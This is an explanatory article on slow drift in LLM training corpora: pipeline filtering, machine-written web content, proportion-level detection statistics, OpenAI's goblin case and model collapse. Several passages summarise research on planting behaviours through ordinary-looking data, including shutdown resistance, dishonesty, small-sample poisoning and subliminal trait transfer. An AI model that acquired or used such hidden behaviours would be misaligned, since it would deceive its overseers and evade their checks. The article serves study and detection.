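# Detecting slow drift in training data when every example looks acceptable

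## How training data is generated, filtered and reused

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It learns from a corpus, a collection of training examples that may include web pages, books, computer code, questions with their answers, and ranked pairs of answers. Before 2022, people wrote almost all of this material. Language models now write much of it, rephrase some of it, and help choose which of the remaining documents a new model will learn from.

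Developers check most training data by per-example review, in which a person or program accepts or rejects each example without considering the others. Every document in a corpus can pass this review while the corpus as a whole changes, because the change is in how often each kind of document occurs. Drift is a change of this sort that builds up over successive batches, where a batch is the set of examples added in one delivery or round of generation. Each batch differs only slightly from the one before. A drifting corpus may lose rare content, such as minority dialects or obscure facts. It may also lean gradually towards one set of values, which a model trained on it can pick up.

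### From web page to corpus

Leading laboratories publish little about their pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw text into training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most steps in the making of the institute's open model family of the same name. The models are much smaller than today's commercial ones, but the steps are typical. The team began with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds a new crawl about once a month. Each release is a batch, and together they held 252.6 billion documents.

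Simple rules first removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents, and near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, leaving 9.8 billion. Finally, a program cut repeated passages out of the remaining documents.

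The next step was a quality filter. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes a common form, which labels each document 0 or 1 and keeps only those labeled 1. The Olmo team used a finer scale. They trained their classifier on four collections as examples of good text. One holds explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and the other three consist largely of conversations with OpenAI's models or text that those models generated. A human-written page therefore tends to score higher the more it resembles a chatbot exchange, so model output affects which documents stay in the corpus even when people wrote all of them.

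A classifier used to filter training data can repeat the same error across many documents. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's engineers found, with training already under way, that their classifiers had been giving high scores to uninformative translated documents such as small talk and advertisements. A filter that consistently favors advertisements changes the make-up of a corpus, even though any single advertisement would do no harm.

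Only the mixing step sets proportions explicitly. The Olmo team sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 levels of quality. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of tests, and adopted that mixture. It raised the shares of science, mathematics and software well above their natural levels. The best pages could appear up to seven times, and many of the worst were dropped. About 3.15 billion distinct web documents reached the final training run, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. Developers change proportions deliberately and on a large scale, so anyone watching for unwanted drift has to allow for that. But nobody set the shares below the topic level, so how much of the text under "Politics" came from one camp depended on what the crawler had found and what the filters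 let through.

### From corpus to model

Pretraining is the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens of selected material, about 57 percent of it from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, meaning generated rather than collected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and models from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrote mathematical web pages.

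In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate complete answers. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million answers, mostly from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Filters removed unfinished reasoning, code that failed its tests, answers that named another developer, and answers whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". The last filter is a rare published case of reviewing each example for values. Other developers leave much of the scoring to judge models, which are language models that label or score examples. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using several judge models to rate each answer's accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

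Preference training uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the better one in each pair. Often a judge model, or a reward model trained to predict how people would rank the answers, does the ranking. The Olmo team took a shortcut for its reasoning model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a very small one, and counted the large model's answer as better. This is a sensible way to teach reasoning, but any other consistent difference between the two models, in tone or attitude, also enters the training signal.

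In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts. Programs checked its mathematics and code, and a judge model scored its general conversation. A reviewer can inspect the prompts before this stage but not the answers, because the model writes them during training.

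### Where model output returns as training data

By 2026, developers commonly used language models to clean and synthesise pretraining text (*DataOrchestra*, 2026). Much of this work is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page as cleaner prose or as questions and answers. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. NVIDIA used one Qwen model to rephrase medium-quality pages from 110 crawls, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens.

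NVIDIA used output from other models at almost every stage of training its larger model of June 2026. Filtered and rephrased web text together made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The pretraining data also included multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by a Qwen model. Towards the end of training, more than ten specialised "teacher" models guided the new model token by token as it wrote.

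At the extreme, some models are trained only on generated text. *SYNTH*, the corpus behind *It's All Training* (2026), contains almost 80 billion tokens that small models generated, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its makers first prompted one large model with rotating instructions, but this produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They then randomly set six attributes of each question, including its type, its difficulty and the kind of user asking, to force more variety.

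Generated text also passes between developers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took most of its web data from NVIDIA's public releases, repeating the rephrased portions several times and leaving out the large medium-quality portion. The rephrasing model's habits can therefore reach developers who never ran it. Within a single company, one model's answers may train its successor directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company had to filter creature words out of its training data after a reward had taught its models to mention goblins. The least direct route is the public web, where people post what models write and the next crawl collects it.

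### Terms for describing a corpus

A batch of 1,000 documents might contain 500 about software, 300 about health, 100 about law, and 100 that each cover a subject found nowhere else in the batch, from beekeeping to Norse grammar. The batch's *distribution* over subjects is the list of each subject's share. The last 100 documents are the distribution's *tail*, the kinds of content that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share, here a tenth.

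A *random sample* is a set drawn so that every document has the same chance of selection. A random sample of twenty documents from this batch would include two from the tail on average, but about one such sample in eight would include none, so an inspector who finds none learns little.

*Entropy* measures the variety in a distribution as a single number, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each kind of document and the sum runs over all kinds. The batch above has an entropy of 2.35 bits. If the next batch has 100 more software documents in place of the tail, its entropy drops to 1.30 bits, although each of its documents may be as good as any in the previous batch.

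*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower value means a better prediction. If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Text written by language models tends to have low perplexity, and some programs use this to detect it.

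An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the list had only two numbers, advice on pruning roses might be (0.9, 0.1), advice on trimming hedges (0.8, 0.2) and a guide to tax returns (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers use them to find texts that mean the same thing but share no wording. For the LFM2 models, filtering out these duplicates removed more examples than any other filter. Embeddings can also be used to compare whole corpora. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, averaged the embeddings of each year's documents in three large web corpora and found that the average moved further from its 2013 position almost every year.

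### How much of the web machines have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (October 2026) made the most thorough estimate of how much of the web is machine-written. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted a page as machine-written if a language model had generated or edited its text, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. To include enough pages from prominent sites, they grouped sites by how heavily the rest of the web links to them, sampled within each group, and then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

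Their estimate for August 2026 is about 24 percent of pages. The 95 percent credible interval is 22.9 to 24.4 percent, meaning that the true share has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share varies a good deal by kind of page.

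| Kind of page | Estimated share machine-written, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% (32.2–33.4) |
| English and another language | 20.2% (19.3–21.0) |
| No English | 17.0% (15.4–18.4) |
| .com sites | 29.5% (28.7–30.2) |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most heavily linked sites | 11.6% (11.2–11.9) |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% (26.5–28.4) |

These figures cover everything a crawl finds, including old pages. Studies of new pages alone give higher figures. For example, Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate by the firm Graphite that machines now write nearly half of newly published English articles.

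The detector is the weak point of any such figure. If it catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, it will flag f = ps + (1 − p)e of all pages, where p is the true machine-written share, so p = (f − e)/(s − e). The team measured e well by running their main detector, an open version of the commercial program Pangram, on 30 crawls from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. It wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones, although they had set it to a false-positive rate of 1 percent on benchmark texts. A check of 20,100 of the old pages with a stronger commercial detector confirmed that these flags were errors.

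The value of s, the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches, is much less certain, because nobody has a set of web pages known to be machine-written. The team estimated it from benchmark collections, where the detector caught only 36 percent of the non-English texts, all generated by 2023 models. If the detector flags 8 percent of pages and e, the rate at which it wrongly flags human text, is 2 percent, then an s of 36 percent puts the true share of machine-written pages at about 18 percent. If the detector catches 70 percent of the machine text on the web today, the true share is about 9 percent. The statistical model lets s differ somewhat between benchmark and web, but after 2022 it relies entirely on a prior assumption to distinguish a better-performing detector from a web with more machine text. A second detector, Binoculars, which uses perplexity, was meant to help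 with the English pages, but on real web pages it flagged human and machine text at almost the same rate. The printed intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, especially for languages other than English. The rise itself and the gap between .com and .gov are still too large to be easily explained by detector error.

Filtering does not keep machine-generated text out of training corpora. In two filtered web corpora, Thomas and colleagues found that a detector's average score stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of tell-tale phrases such as "rich tapestry". Much of the change they measured in topics and embeddings began long before that, partly because Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, so even a corpus free of machine-generated text becomes a less reliable baseline over time. The average quality score hardly moved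 over the same years in two of their three corpora, so a manager who monitored only that score in those corpora would have missed these changes.

Training datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. At 250 words a minute, day and night, one person would need more than 30,000 years to read the pretraining text of Olmo 3, and about 40 years to read the fine-tuning set in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which contained 871,000 examples after filtering by rules and by models. An overseer, whether a laboratory's own data team or an outside auditor, therefore has to rely on statistics computed over the whole corpus, a random sample small enough to read, and the behaviour of models trained on the data. A useful conclusion about the corpus would include how large a shift in its proportions this evidence could have revealed, after how many batches, and how often the same method raises a false alarm.

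## Why checks on single examples miss a change in proportions

The argument that per-example review can miss a change that alters the model has three premises:

1. The verdict on an example depends on that example alone.
2. A corpus can change just by containing more of some kinds of acceptable example and fewer of others.
3. What a model learns depends on the proportions of its training data.

Suppose a reviewer accepts any sound recipe. If every recipe is sound, a batch of 900 meat recipes and 100 vegetarian ones passes, and so does a batch of 100 meat recipes and 900 vegetarian ones, although models trained on the two batches would probably suggest different recipes. Let p(x) be the share of example x in a batch, and let r(x) be 1 if the reviewer accepts x and 0 if not. The pass rate is Σ p(x) r(x). When r(x) = 1 for every example in both batches, both pass rates are 1, regardless of the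 shares. A more accurate reviewer would not help, because even a perfect one would accept all 1,000 recipes in each batch. However, the premises of this argument all have exceptions, and some of these suggest a better check.

### Reviewers who remember earlier batches

A person who has read recipes all week may notice that they no longer include meat, because she is comparing them with earlier ones she remembers rather than judging each recipe alone. This can work for a large or odd change, but it works badly for a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent, because people do not keep counts. A large batch also has to be split among many reviewers, so each sees only a small part of it. A judge model that scores each example in a fresh prompt has no record of the others.

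Deduplication also compares examples with each other, but it limits only copies, so a thousand differently worded articles that take the same view would all pass.

Even someone who reads a whole dataset may not foresee how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets, typically of about 150 questions and answers. The datasets were meant to read like ordinary training data while giving a model some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

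The team then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose, from a list of eight, a behaviour that training on each dataset would produce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50 percent, because many of the datasets produced several of the behaviours. A frontier model was right in 86 percent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the datasets. When only the behaviour that a dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers were right in 21 percent of trials and the model in 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

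These were quick readings, with a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, and the search had favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict. Some of the datasets also failed to produce their effect when the team trained on them again. Still, the problem occurs outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite business-skills data that looked ordinary but made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it. An overseer therefore has to notice that a batch has changed and work out what the change will do to a model, and reading the batch carefully may not be enough for either.

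### New kinds of text

Drift often involves more than reweighting. A new generator or supplier brings in texts that no earlier batch contained, and strictly speaking every generated document is new, so the second premise has to be about kinds of example, not exact texts. Per-example review can stop a new kind that is unacceptable, but an acceptable one passes, and its share rises from zero. New kinds are easier to notice in one respect, because a single example is enough to show that something has changed, whereas a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent shows up only in a count.

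Reweighting is enough by itself to change a model, as experiments with a method called logit-linear selection show. The method, from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, picks examples out of an existing set of ranked answer pairs. The experimenter writes a system prompt s that describes a trait, and for each question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ computes

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)],

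where p is the probability that a "teacher" model gives to an answer. The score w measures how much the prompt strengthens the teacher's preference for the answer already marked as better. The experimenter adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preference training on pairs selected in this way strengthened the trait more than training on a random subset did. Nobody had written or edited an example to produce the trait.

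A version of the method for ordinary questions and answers raised only four of the eight behaviours that Ye and colleagues tested. The selection in these experiments was also deliberate. A quality filter could have the same effect by accident if its scores correlate with some trait, but these experiments do not measure how often that happens.

### How closely a model follows proportions

Several controlled experiments support the third premise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on eleven mixtures of two groups' survey answers, and the models' answers shifted with the mixture. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these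 frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the time when the errors were random, and 48.8 percent when all errors for a given type of problem followed one false rule. Training therefore corrected for random errors to some extent, but reproduced consistent ones about as often as they occurred. The model reproduced a different false rule, which spoiled only one step of the calculation, somewhat less often than it occurred, so consistency is not the whole explanation. Gradual drift in a corpus is more like the consistent errors, since its examples all lean in the same direction.

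Acceptable examples can also do harm because the examples that would balance them are missing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. Its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples included about 250 that correct a false claim about an invention, such as "James Watt did not invent the airplane". Every one of these answers is right, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any. But the finished model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. False denials became less common when Murray and colleagues trained further models with fewer of the corrections, or with added examples that confirm true claims.

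The effect of one kind of example may not change smoothly with its share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), models learned facts from biographies mixed into other text, and their recall jumped once the biographies' share passed a threshold. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. A rare subject's share could therefore fall with little effect until a further small drop left the model unable to recall most facts about it.

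Examples can even have more effect when they make up a smaller share of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, responded in German to 72.0 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

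The effect rose and then fell as the share of lists from the German-instructed model increased. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when none came from that model, 58.7 percent when 30 percent did, and zero again when all did. Clarke and colleagues suggest that without contrasting lists, the trained model cannot connect the German habit with the name. They found a similar pattern with examples of cheating on a stated scoring criterion, so the effect is not confined to harmless habits. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly clear it.

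The third premise has one clear exception. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour almost regardless of how much other text it learned from.

### Averages of single scores

Many reviewers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a data team may plot the average for each batch. Each score still ignores the rest of the batch, but the average depends on the proportions of different kinds of examples, so comparing two averages tests the batch and goes beyond per-example review. If a kind makes up a share p of one batch and q of the next, and its examples have an average score s in both, the batch average changes by Σ (q − p) s, summed over all kinds.

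Tracking the average quality score is a narrow test, because the average moves only when content shifts between kinds with different scores. In the batch from the previous section, a tenth of the documents are on rare subjects. Suppose these average 78 out of 100 for quality and the others average 80, which makes the batch average 79.8. If software documents replace all the rare ones, the average rises to 80.0, so the chart shows a slight improvement even though the batch no longer covers the rare subjects.

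A score that measures the change the team is worried about works much better. A judge model could rate each document's political lean, without rejecting any, and the team could compare the batch averages. A shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation is too small to see in one document, but the team could detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, by scoring about 6,300 documents from each batch.

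In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) names the case where a measure looks normal while a system is failing. She cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell 6.5-fold. She distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that went unseen because nobody had set up the right measurement. A change in proportions is usually the second kind, since anyone who holds the corpus can count its contents, but it is hard to know what to count.

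### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case at a large company is trivial. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject the answer.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had happened to come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Their overall frequency did not seem alarming at the time.

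Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered at the time. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. A trend on the web would have affected all the personalities more evenly.

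OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that models had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. If creature words had no effect on the reward, the figure should have been close to 50 percent.

The reward applied only to training under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.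 OpenAI did not report training a model without those examples to see whether it used the words less, so the explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly.

Later experiments help explain why a habit trained under one prompt spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to mention goblins, or to acquire one of three other habits, under 15 different system prompts. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training. The closer a prompt was to the default, the more widely the habit spread to other prompts, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. A habit also spread further if the model had earlier been fine-tuned without a system prompt, even on a different habit. This resembles the situation at a company that trains its models in many stages. However, every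 answer in the goblin data mentioned goblins, which trains the habit much more strongly than a reward that slightly favours it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy prompt. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's standing instructions not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

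A per-example rule like this filter can stop drift once someone knows which kind of content is growing, because a program can then reject every example of it. The rule also removes legitimate examples. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a similar rule against a political opinion would remove that opinion from the corpus entirely.

### How many answers it takes to see one word

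OpenAI gives the rise in "goblin" as a percentage, so estimating how hard it was to detect requires assuming a starting rate. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 contained the word before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 1,000 did afterwards, a rise of 175 percent. About three in four people who each read 100 of the later answers would not see the word at all.

The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each period is

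n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent when nothing has changed, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80 percent. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.00275, n is about 9,600. In samples of that size one would expect the word in about 10 answers before the launch and 26 after it. Chance alone gives the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of about 6, so a gap of 17 will usually stand out.

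ChatGPT gives far more than 9,600 answers a day, so OpenAI had enough data, but it had no reason to count mentions of goblins until one employee gave it one. The formula assumes that someone has chosen the word in advance, and searching thousands of words at once requires a stricter threshold. It also assumes that the answers are independent, so the overseer needs more of them if many come from the same few users or prompts.

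Detecting a change takes many more answers when the word is rarer or the change is smaller. If the word had started at 1 in 10,000 answers, detecting the same 175 percent rise would take about 96,000 answers from each period. If the rise from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000 had come in ten equal steps of about 11 percent each, detecting the first step would take about 1.5 million answers from each batch. Detecting the full rise by comparing the last batch with the original would still take only 9,600 from each. An overseer who compares each batch only with the one before it can therefore miss a change that would be easy to see over a longer interval.

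A total over many answers can reveal a change that a single answer can't, because small pieces of evidence add up. Suppose the overseer knows that the old rate was 1 in 1,000 and wants to know whether it has become 2.75 in 1,000. An answer that contains the word is 2.75 times as probable under the new rate as under the old, which is weak evidence. An answer without the word is very slightly less probable under the new rate. Taking the natural logarithm of each ratio gives amounts that can be added, +1.01 for an answer with the word and −0.00175 for an answer without it. If the rate has risen, the average is about +0.001 per answer. After 4,500 answers the expected total is about 4.6, the logarithm of 100, so the answers together are typically about 100 times as probable under the new rate. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation in it grows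 only with the square root of that number.

Human preferences can be just as hard to detect in a single judgement. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training that included human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the earlier one. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words the later version favoured and one with few.

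The participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. Detecting a preference this close to an even split with 80 percent power requires about 3,400 independent ratings. Juzek and Ward had 4,039, after excluding nearly half the participants for careless answers. They had also picked pairs that differed unusually strongly, so the preference in ordinary pairs is probably weaker. Meta's own preference data is not public, and the study cannot show that the same preference produced the model's habit. It does show that raters can lean consistently towards certain words even when no single choice reveals it.

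One abstract with the word "delve" is weak evidence of anything, since people used the word before chatbots existed, but such evidence adds up across many abstracts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which used the excess of certain words to infer that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024.

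### Outliers, wrong labels and sudden contamination

Data teams look for several faults that resemble drift but need different checks. An *outlier* is an example unlike the rest, such as a page of garbled characters among recipes. A program can find it by measuring how far each example lies from the others. A drifting corpus need not contain any outliers, and a corpus that is losing its rarer kinds of examples has fewer outliers over time. A program that counts outliers as defects may then rate the corpus as cleaner.

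A *mislabelled item* has a wrong answer attached, or has the worse of two answers marked as the better. A person who knows the subject can find the error in the item itself and correct it. Tülu 3's corrections about inventions contained no such error. The remedy there was to change how many examples of each kind the model saw, which relabelling could not have done.

*Sudden contamination* occurs when foreign material arrives in one delivery, for example when a supplier sends a file of spam or when test questions leak into the training set. A large amount of it makes the proportions jump from one batch to the next, and an overseer can often trace the jump to a date and a source. A few hundred planted documents among billions hardly change the proportions, so a search for strange individual documents is more likely to find them. Drift can't be traced to a date because neighbouring batches look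 alike, and the change appears only when someone compares batches far apart in time or keeps a running total of the small differences.

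## Loss of rare content and how to measure it

Tail loss is a fall in the share of a corpus made up of rare kinds of content, or in the number of rare kinds it contains. Either can fall without the other. For example, if a developer keeps every old document and adds an equal amount of generated text about common subjects, no subject disappears, but the share of each rare one halves. When a model generates text that imitates a batch, the total amount of rare material may stay the same while covering fewer subjects.

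As in the earlier example of average scores, a corpus can lose its tail while its quality rises. Tail loss differs from collapse onto a few outputs, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time and anyone who reads twenty answers will notice. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe the two as stages. A model loses information about the tails in early model collapse. By late model collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. A corpus can stay in the early stage indefinitely.

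Intended filtering and unwanted loss of rare content can produce the same counts, so telling them apart requires a record of what the filters were meant to do. Suppose a team removes spam that made up 20 percent of a batch. The share of everything else should then rise by a quarter. If the share of documents in some dialect instead stays at 0.4 percent, the filter has also removed a fifth of those documents.

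### How copying loses rare kinds

Rare content can disappear even when the model is unbiased. Suppose a model learns the exact share of each kind of document in a batch, then generates a new batch of n documents. A kind with share p is missing from one draw with probability 1 − p, and from all n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

The earlier example batch of 1,000 documents had three common subjects and 100 rare ones with one document each. Each rare subject has p = 0.001, so the probability that the next batch will lack it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. That probability is 5 percent for a subject with three documents and 0.004 percent for one with ten. Once a subject is missing, the next model learns a share of zero and never generates it, so the subject can return only if somebody adds outside data.

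Each subject's expected share stays at p from round to round, because the subjects that survive gain on average what the others lose. But a share of zero is permanent, so losses accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process runs long enough, one subject takes over the whole batch, and that each subject's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A subject that starts with a share of 0.001 therefore has a 99.9 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

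Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a kind has λ examples in the original batch, the probability that it still occurs after k rounds is approximately

1 − exp(−λ gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k, and after ten rounds it is 0.17. A subject that started with one document then has a 16 percent chance of surviving, one that started with ten has an 82 percent chance, and one that started with fifty is almost certain to survive. The example batch would then cover about 16 of its 100 rare subjects, but the expected total number of documents on them would still be 100.

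A larger corpus protects any kind of content whose count grows with it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected number of rounds before only one kind is left is proportional to n times the entropy of the original data. They calculate that with today's volume of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a subject with a single document has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the corpus is.

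Real generators also cut off part of the tail by design. With top-p sampling, a common setting, a model keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90 percent, and discards the rest. Content that depends on a discarded token will not appear however much text the model writes. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists this setting among the causes of truncated tails, along with low sampling temperature and finite sample size. *SynthSentry* (2026) concludes that because the tail is cut off rather than evenly thinned, an overseer needs a measure that responds to the tail and not to the average document.

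### How selection sharpens a corpus

The other main mechanism is selection that favours what is already common. In a simple model of it, each round raises every share to a power a greater than 1 and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

pᵢ′ = pᵢᵃ / Σⱼ pⱼᵃ.

The rescaling affects all kinds equally, so if one kind was R times rarer than another, it becomes Rᵃ times rarer. After r rounds it is R to the power aʳ times rarer. With a = 1.1 and a kind that starts 1,000 times rarer than the commonest one, the figures are:

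| Round | Times rarer than the commonest kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 9,800 |
| 4 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 68,000 |

A power of 1.1 is a mild preference. In the first round, the curator keeps examples of the rare kind half as often as those of the most common kind, since 1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2. If that ratio stayed constant, the rare kind would be 32,000 times rarer than the most common kind after five rounds. The actual figure is 68,000 because the preference grows stronger as the kind becomes rarer. In the example batch, the combined share of the 100 rare subjects would fall from 10 percent to 5.8 percent after one round and 0.3 percent after five.

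Nobody has measured a power of 1.1 for a real pipeline, but there is evidence for the kind of preference the formula describes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that annotators tend to favour the answer with the higher probability under a base model, even when two answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned those judgements perfectly would still give conventional answers higher scores. Low temperature has a similar effect by design. A temperature of T raises the probability of each next token to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.7 means a power of 1.43. The effect on whole subjects may differ.

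Selection does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce too much variety. Generating more text reduces the losses from copying but does not cure sharpening. Sharpening removes rare kinds in a predictable order, while copying loses them at random. Sharpening alone never reduces a kind's share to zero, but it soon makes the kind so rare that the next batch will probably contain none of it.

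### The model-collapse dispute

A 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues brought these ideas to wide attention. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model was given each 64-token passage in the training set and generated the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text that the first model assigned high probability to, but also some that it would never have produced. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the experiment combined copying with sharpening.

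When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers add new data to old data rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's models. The average error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data.

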